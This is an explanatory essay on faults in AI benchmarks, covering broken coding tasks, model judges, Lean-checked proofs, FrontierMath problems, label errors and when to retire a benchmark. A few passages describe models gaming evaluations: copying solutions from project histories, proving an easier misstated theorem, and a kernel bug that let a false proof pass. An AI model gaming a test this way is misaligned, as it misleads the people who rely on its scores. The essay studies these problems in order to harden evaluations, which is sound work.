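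Models can score above 70% even with 30% of the tasks broken, and the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to reject incomplete work. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The Decoder adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

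Other audits of the same tasks give broadly similar figures. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone, but nobody has measured how often these judges wrongly flag sound tasks on this benchmark. An independent audit reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI's most substantial response came in October 2026, when it released a revised benchmark with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it and reports more changes than the estimate would suggest. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, for a total of 480 (66%).

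Most of the difference comes from what they counted. In 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only files used for grading, for example to stop the grader running a whole project's tests when only a few were needed. The closest match to OpenAI's complaint about strict tests is the 156 tasks (21%) whose tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted.

The team repaired these tasks by editing the instructions, not the tests. If the tests themselves were wrong, the team removed the task. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the folder's name if an application's own name was unreadable, so models reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No model had solved the task before the team added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending. All five systems in a follow-up test then solved it.

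For each correction that came out of the audits, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions. The team kept the correction only if that fix passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instructions contain enough information. Stating the missing detail also removes the advantage of a model that remembers it.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. As with FrontierMath, the corrections showed that the strongest models were already close to saturating the benchmark. Some of the solutions may still be memorised, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues also released 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but these don't separate the top four systems either.

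### When another model does the grading

Mathematics benchmarks often use a model as the grader because the same answer can be written in many forms. The grader receives the question, the answer key and the response, and judges whether the response matches the key.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They edited 647 of the 4,428 olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH and set aside 247 that the judges couldn't grade properly, such as problems that ask for a proof or refer to a missing picture. Five models answered the other 4,181, and two judges graded the same answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for grading, and the more capable GPT-5 mini.

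| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. The gap between the judges' scores also tended to widen as the problems got harder. Omni-Judge's score for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter.

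To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the problem or key was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one problem, the key gave the height of a cone as 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected the model's answer of (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

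The 96.4% applies to the disagreements, which make up about 8% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's total barely changed because the disagreements went both ways. The published scores imply that GPT-5 mini accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected almost 150 that Omni-Judge accepted. A judge can therefore make many mistakes without changing a model's score much, but it distorts the ranking when its mistakes cancel for one model and not for another. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so the cause of Gemini 3 Pro's larger gain is less certain. They also couldn't detect mistakes that both judges made.

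Using a better judge doesn't fix errors in the answer key. In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the problem or its key was at fault. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right after wrongly judging the two answers equivalent.

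## Hard problems whose solutions a machine can check

A program could have tested part of GPT-5's answer about pairs of whole numbers without the faulty answer key. To confirm that the pair 9 and 2 works, it only has to divide 85 by 17. Confirming that infinitely many pairs work takes a proof, which a program can also check if someone writes it in a formal language.

Some benchmark builders therefore store no answers. They ask the model for an object or a formal proof, and a program checks what the model submits. This also lets them use problems that nobody has solved.

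### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a user writes a theorem's statement and then its proof. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and axioms. Ideally, a person then has to read only the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that most people couldn't check line by line.

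A benchmark also needs protection against a model that cheats, for instance by proving an easier theorem with the same name. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, uses a program called Comparator for this. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how it works:

1. The benchmark supplies a trusted copy of the conjecture's statement. The model may prove either the conjecture or its negation.
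2. Comparator compiles the trusted copy and the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It rejects the submission unless the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is identical to the trusted version.
4. It rejects any proof that assumes more than Lean's three standard axioms. This catches "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.
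5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from scratch.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement of the theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. On a benchmark that accepts disproofs, a model would get full credit for giving this counterexample.

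Questions with wrong answer keys are concentrated among those that models fail. But a misstated conjecture is often easier than the intended one, so models are more likely to solve it surprisingly quickly. Auditors should therefore start with the problems that models solve, which takes little work when there are few. Some misstatements make a problem harder or impossible, however, and auditors would miss these if they checked only the solved problems.

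A model may not detect that a problem is suspiciously easy. A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive describes an AI tool that proved a wrongly stated lemma, a small step towards a larger theorem, without detecting anything odd. The contributor expected the mistake to surface eventually, when someone tried to use the lemma, but a benchmark item has no later step that would expose such a mistake.

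Translating a problem into Lean can also require choosing between several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set. An earlier AI agent disproved it under one definition of density and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

Keeping the formal statement fixed prevents people from calling a result "checked in Lean" when the code proves a different statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Rute (2025) had recommended fixed statement files for open problems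 in general, but warned that these could also be wrong.

Checking a formal statement is easiest when it uses only elementary ideas. For example, Erdős conjectured that only finitely many powers of 2 can be written in base 3 using just 0s and 1s, as 4 (11) and 256 (100111) can. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, is much harder to state formally. Xena reports that one Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library, and a mistake in any of the definitions could change the meaning of the statement.

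### A false proof that passed

The kernel itself can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that Lean accepted. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report on 28 July.

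According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the bug also worked against Comparator and could have made the kernel accept any theorem. A bug like this could let a model pass every item on the benchmark, whereas a wrong answer key spoils only one. The bug is also easier to notice, since a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention.

A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical of such checkers, and its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof, which is a good reason to use a second checker.

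By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. A benchmark with a handful of accepted proofs can easily run each one through every kernel.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some much more important than others. Many of those that AI solved first were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Epoch AI therefore asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, to choose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones from the 652 still open. The solution to each problem he chose had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

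Bloom acknowledges that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new insight might solve several of them. Three other items come from a single problem about how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate item. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could be worth 4.4 percentage points.

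The Lean statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns that Epoch AI's team are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

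Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These don't count towards its score. Across these attempts and the benchmark run, the model solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
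| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

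All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The standard run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release, described in the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They don't give the internal model a benchmark score either, because OpenAI didn't follow Epoch AI's protocol.

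### The work of formalising a proof

A model can find a correct proof and still fail because it can't write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite but that Lean's library didn't contain.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates that the AI computation needed to solve an open problem costs $110 on average, while formalising a solution costs $940. These averages are very uncertain and come from different groups of problems, 9 for solving and 49 for formalising. But if they are roughly right, a $300 limit would stop many models from formalising a proof they had already found. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

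### Checking an object instead of a proof

Epoch AI's other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids Lean partly to keep mathematical ability separate from skill at formalising. Each problem requires an answer that is hard to find but easy to check, and comes with its own checking program, called a verifier.

One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't search all the ways of filling 446,224 cells.

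An editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed the problems, which fall into four levels of significance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes them roughly as follows:

- **Moderately interesting:** at least two independent teams have worked on the problem, and it is at least ten years old.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved a problem like this.
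- **Major advance:** mathematicians across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
- **Breakthrough:** most mathematicians would want to know about the result, and it could be among the year's best.

These levels can change with hindsight. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem that AI solved came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and Brian had rated it moderately interesting. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem because it fell below the minimum level of significance.

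It can also be unclear who deserves credit for a solution, even after a verifier confirms it. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people had found with Claude. A day earlier, it had credited humans with solving a problem about a group called M23, because one of the solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label and reclassified several problems.

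The verifiers also have faults. Epoch AI tests them on similar problems with known solutions, but in July it removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof.

A verifier can confirm that an object works but can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty by accepting disproofs.

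Some doubtful problems turn out to be solvable. Epoch AI included one that amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

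### Few solved problems, and a short useful life

Very hard problems produce a floor effect. On FrontierMath Erdős, the four models other than GPT-6 Astra all scored zero, so the benchmark can't distinguish between them. A model able to solve 3% of such problems would still score zero on 68 of them about one time in eight. GPT-6 Astra solved two, so its lead over the other models is only 1.4 standard errors. Its successes were probably not luck, since it solved those two problems in all ten attempts, but the other models had only one try at each problem.

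With so few successes, counting or excluding one result can change the score substantially. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but the attempt cost $405. Epoch AI's software had calculated the spending using another model's lower prices, so the attempt continued past the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably excluded the result, but counting it would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

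Adding easier open problems would give weaker models something to solve, but solved problems would still lose their value because later models may learn the published solutions in training. Epoch AI retires solved problems from Open Problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, it plans to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

That guards against contamination but creates a bias. If Epoch AI removed the 17 conjectures solved by October, GPT-6 Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, because every conjecture it had solved would be gone. A new model would still have a chance on all 51. This is the same handicap a filter model has, so the original score should stay on record beside the new one.

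The supply of good problems may also shrink quickly. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026.

### Unsolved questions without a proof checker

Both FrontierMath sets lean towards number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of subjects, including history and science fiction as well as mathematics. Its 500 questions had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The selection began with about three million unanswered questions. Rules based on age, views and votes left 33,916, AI models' judgements of clarity and difficulty reduced these to 7,685, and human reviewers helped to select the final set.

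These questions have no answer key, so AI models validate the answers. In the standard procedure, a model first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and then judges whether the answer is correct. It makes each check three times, and the answer has to pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without showing them the answer key. The most precise validator approved 40 answers, of which 16 matched the key. It rejected 49 of the 65 answers that matched. Rejecting every answer would have been right slightly more often, 87% of the time instead of 85.4%. Some of the 24 apparent false approvals may have been correct answers to questions with a wrong key, so these figures could understate the validator's accuracy.

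The rankings also changed with the validator, and four different models came first under at least one. Nie and colleagues therefore use validators only to decide which answers people should check. By September 2025, validators had passed at least one model's answer on 144 questions. People had checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10, all in mathematics, physics, statistics or computing. The true share may be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right.

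UQ has a floor effect too, since ten solved questions are only 2% of the set. Some of its questions may also be unanswered because few people tried them, and a model with good web search could find their answers without any new reasoning.

### Where experts have to grade

A proof checker can't verify the answers to most questions in biology, medicine and the humanities. A formal proof starts from axioms, but whether a drug works or why a treaty failed depends on evidence about the world. Experiments can test some biological predictions, but they are slow and their results can be wrong. A program can check parts of an answer, such as a calculation or whether a cited paper exists. Checking citations would have helped with UQ, where models often cited references that didn't exist.

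Expert grading covers more than machine checking. In First Proof, a mathematics project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, four AI systems attempted ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, with two or three reading each one. They judged originality, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Submissions for seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

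The same approach could work in other subjects. Partial credit would reduce the floor effect, because a nearly correct answer would score higher than a useless one. Experts can also accept a good answer that the question's author didn't expect. For the noble gas question, a grader could give credit to a model that answered "radon" and explained why it excluded oganesson.

Refereeing takes a lot of work. With two or three referees each, 39 submissions need 78 to 117 reviews, and the organisers have to repeat the work for every new system. Referees also disagree, so the organisers should publish how often they do. They could check whether the referees' standards had changed by mixing some earlier submissions into each new round without telling the referees.

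## Deciding what a flawed benchmark still shows, and when to correct or retire it

A benchmark with wrong answer keys can still show which of two models is better, even if it misstates how accurate they are. Suppose a fifth of its items are faulty, and model A scores 60% while model B scores 55%. If both models match the key on 5% of the faulty items, the score equation puts their accuracy on the sound items at about 74% and 68%. A is still ahead, by slightly more than five points. But A's score understates its accuracy on the sound items by almost 14 points, and would wrongly place it below a safety threshold of 70%.

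The example makes the ranking look reliable by assuming that the faulty items affect both models equally. Corrected benchmarks show how often this is true.

### Rankings before and after correction

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one sent for review. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet. Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers largely unchanged.

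Correcting the labels changed how models ranked on the 1,428 mislabelled ImageNet images for which the workers agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. Part of the reversal is probably arithmetic, since a model that matches more of the wrong labels has fewer images left on which to match the right ones. The software also used ResNet-50's predictions to find the errors and propose new labels, which may have favoured that network and related ones.

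Images with corrected labels made up only 2.9% of the test set after the researchers removed images with no clear label. If that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Benchmarks built from models' failures often have more errors than that, but correcting them has mostly left the rankings unchanged.

| Corrected benchmark | Items affected | Change in order | Change in scores |
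|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified | About 26% of text-only questions | None among seven models, except one broken tie | Up 7.8 to 11.5 points |
| FrontierMath, version 2 | 42% corrected or removed | Ranking stayed similar | Higher across the board |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% with no correct label | Top ten models moved by up to two places | Best model up 1.0 or 8.0 points, depending on the scoring |

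The HLE-Verified result is a little weaker than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points before the corrections and 1.4 after, but the simple formula gives that gap a standard error of about 1.5 points, so their order could easily be luck both times. The broken tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max is even less reliable. In Zhai and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 4.5 ends up 0.6 points ahead, but the gains stated in their text would put Qwen3-Max ahead by 0.2.

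For ImageNet-Hard, Guo measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. With strict scoring, tau was 0.93, so only about one pair in 29 changed order.

### When the order should change

By the score equation, with e for the share of faulty items, p for accuracy on the sound ones and m for how often a model matches the key on the faulty ones, the observed gap between two models is

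(1 − e)(p_A − p_B) + e(m_A − m_B)

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's items are faulty and model A leads model B by 2 points on the sound items. That lead adds 1.6 points to A's overall lead, so B will still come out ahead if it scores more than 8 points higher than A on the faulty items. If A leads by 10 points on the sound items, B needs an advantage of more than 40 points on the faulty ones. Correcting the benchmark should therefore reorder only models whose scores are close, unless the faults affect the models very unequally.

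A wrong answer key to a numerical question lowers all models' scores by about the same amount. Faults in the grader are more likely to affect models differently, because models format and phrase their answers differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, a public evaluation project. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks where a free-text answer had to match a label exactly, and 0.74 on ten others. The lower correlation is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model the expected format, and the new study's prompts didn't. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these correlations are rough.

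*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found something similar in cybersecurity. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers, but they rank the same ten models quite differently. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attacker identification, and a model could move by up to five places on severity. The benchmarks also differ in how they extract answers and handle aliases, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, which are names for the same hacking group. Their questions aren't identical either, which may explain some of the disagreement.

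Memorised answers and tests that reward one way of writing a fix also affect some models more than others. This helps explain why loosening or tightening the tests on SWE-bench Verified changed the order of its top models, whose scores were close together.

### The size of a lead and the level of a score

If faulty items affect all models equally, they shrink the gaps between them, so correcting the items should widen the gaps. On HLE-Verified, several gaps narrowed instead. Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead of GPT-5.2 overall, but its lead fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, Gemini 3 Pro went from 4.6 points ahead with the original text and keys to 3.6 points behind with the corrected ones. GPT-5.2 may really be better at those questions, or the corrections may have moved some keys towards the answers it tends to give.

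A model's score depends on how the benchmark is corrected. Guo rescored the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet in two ways. Lenient scoring accepted the original label and every object that annotators had found in the image, which raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only the objects that annotators had found, and excluded images that contained none of ImageNet's classes. On the remaining images, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance. Under strict scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its apparent errors but lost credit for 13% of its apparent successes because the object it had named wasn't in the image.

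Corrections can also change conclusions about whole groups of models. Researchers judge a model's robustness by comparing its accuracy on hard images with what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, models trained on images paired with text did 3.7 points worse than predicted under the original labels and 2.1 points better under the corrected ones. However, AI judges supplied many of those corrections. On the half with human corrections, the shortfall only shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

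### Hardt's case for trusting rankings

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay introducing Moritz Hardt's 2025 book of the same title, argues that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Most of Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset that resembles ImageNet in little except size. The best-known network designs, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, doesn't carry over even between similar datasets.

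Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that a builder comparing two classifiers on a yes-or-no task should spend a limited budget on one label for each of many items, instead of several labels for each of a few. Suppose the builder can afford 3,000 labels and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 1,000 items cuts the error rate to 2.8%, so the comparison shows 94% of the true gap in accuracy. Using one label on each of 3,000 items shows only 80% of the gap, but the standard error is smaller by a factor of 1.7, so the measured gap is about one and a half times as large relative to its standard error.

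This is good advice when unlabelled items are easy to get and the errors are random. On an expert benchmark, though, writing a question takes more work than checking it. Among questions that every model fails, errors are far from random and may affect more than half.

Hardt himself describes several limits to the argument. Image classifiers learned from the same training set, but today's language models learn from different, largely unknown collections of text, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task data before comparing them, which outsiders often can't do with a company's closed model. He also warns that adding weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can change the order at the top. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three tasks, B beats A on the third, and the leaderboard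 averages their ranks. If two new models do badly on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens from 1.3 to 2, while B's stays at 1.7, so B takes first place.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as someone who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, so he is not defending current leaderboards.

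More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0, where all differences are noise, to 1, where the ranking would fully carry over to new conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models alone, because some models do much better with one scaffold than with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by less than 0.1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

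Hardt's claim is well supported for classifiers trained on the same data. For frontier models, a ranking is still more reliable than an absolute score, but mainly when the gap between models is large, the testing conditions are the same and contamination is unlikely. The most important objection is that some decisions can't use a ranking at all. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, accepts that a benchmark can guide research while its scores drift. On ImageNet-V2, the fresh set of photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points while the order of the models held almost perfectly. But a model can rank above another without being ready to use.

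### Thresholds and safety decisions

A score must be accurate to be compared with a threshold, and faulty items limit how high it can go. If 35% of the items are faulty and models never match the key on them, no model can reach a threshold of 70%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts corrected the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the average score of GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On CMT-Benchmark, another physics test, it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Low scores on leading benchmarks had suggested that frontier models still struggled with advanced physics. The corrected scores cover only the questions that the experts kept, and they may be somewhat too high if the experts checked the model's failures more closely than its successes. Even so, the original scores were a poor basis for judging what the model couldn't do.

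OpenAI uses evaluation results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework for safety. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The audit gives no example of a flawed evaluation leading to a wrong decision.

Contamination can make a score too high, because a model that remembers the answers can pass a threshold without having the capability. How harmful this is depends on what the score is used to decide. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too high may lead to unnecessary precautions, while one that is too low may leave a real danger unnoticed. In a test of whether a model is good enough to advise patients, a score that is too high is the dangerous error.

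Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore use the highest accuracy consistent with the score. This is the score divided by 1 − e, where e is the share of faulty items, and it assumes that the model never matched the key on a faulty item. If between 10% and 25% of the items may be faulty, a score of 60% is compatible with an accuracy of up to 80% on the sound items, so it can't rule out that the model reaches a 70% threshold. Only a score below 52.5% could, and the cutoff would be lower still after allowing for sampling error. For a safety test with a few dozen tasks, experts can also feasibly read the failed attempts to see whether the grader rejected correct work.

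Koyejo adds that who is harmed by a mistake depends on how the benchmark is used. A research team that misreads a benchmark may waste one of its own training runs, but when a model wrongly passes a safety test, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can run a pilot before relying on a product, but a regulator often has to decide based on the published evidence. An error rate that is acceptable for guiding research may therefore be too high for a safety threshold.

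### Correcting a benchmark after release

The builder of a benchmark should first give outsiders a way to report errors, and preferably pay them for each confirmed one. Payment can attract specialists the builder would not have found, but it doesn't make the reported errors representative of all the errors in the benchmark. An AI company has good reason to report an error in the answer key that lowered its model's score, and little reason to report one that raised it. The builder should therefore pay equally for both kinds and also audit a random sample of items. Outsiders can't report errors in private items, so people with access need to audit those.

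Every change to the questions, the answer keys or the grader needs a new version number. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) went from 3,000 questions to 2,500 public ones. If a model answered 600 of the 3,000 correctly and all of those stayed in, its score would rise from 20% to 24% without any change in the model. HLE-Verified has since added a second set of questions and answer keys. Zhai and colleagues released its 689 uncertain questions with labels for the source of doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so specialists may change the set again. A score reported only as "HLE" could refer to any of these versions.

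After a correction, the builder has to update the scores of older models. If only the key or the grader has changed, the builder can regrade stored responses. If the wording has changed, the models have to answer the question again, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. Saving every response from the start and releasing corrections in batches make updating scores much easier. Anyone using the benchmark for a safety threshold also has to revise the threshold, or a model could cross it just because someone corrected the answer key.

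Guo recommends publishing accuracy on the corrected labels next to the original score. The original score can still be compared with older results, and the difference between the two shows how much the label errors affected accuracy. When experts disagree about what counts as correct, a strict and a lenient score are more informative than a single compromise.

Outside reviews can help if builders publish enough to check. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks. Later that month, it graded one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because it lacked information.

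### When to retire it

Maintainers should normally try to correct a benchmark before deciding to retire it, because faulty items can hide saturation. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro both seemed to leave the best models room to improve until corrections raised the top scores to 88% and 99.4%. Correction is also fairly cheap. At GPQA's rates, having two experts check 1,000 questions costs $50,000. If 30% are faulty, the remaining 700 would cost about $140,000 to replace.

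A benchmark is ready for retirement if its best models still can't be told apart after its errors are corrected, even when they are compared question by question. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reached that point long ago. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 errors on 10,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues found that 15 of those images have labels that most of their reviewers didn't accept. A further gain on MNIST may therefore mean only that a model has matched more wrong labels.

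Contamination is a second reason to retire a benchmark, and correcting the items doesn't remove it. If models have memorised the solutions, a repaired task may be fair to a new model but still fail to measure its ability. Contamination was part of OpenAI's case for dropping SWE-bench Verified. A builder can keep using such a benchmark by replacing the public items with unpublished ones, but the result is essentially a new benchmark and needs a new name or version.

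A benchmark can also stop being useful. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) argues that a good benchmark should help answer a larger question than whether AI can do one specific task. Once that larger question is answered, more items of the same kind add little, even if their answer keys are perfect.

Maintainers can retire a benchmark for one use and keep it for others. A benchmark with an uncertain error rate is unsuitable for ruling out a dangerous capability, but it may still show whether a new training method helped. A benchmark that frontier models have saturated can still be useful for comparing small, cheap models, or for checking that a new model hasn't lost an old skill. The maintainer should state which uses the scores still support and keep the old results online, since they may be the only record of how discontinued models performed.
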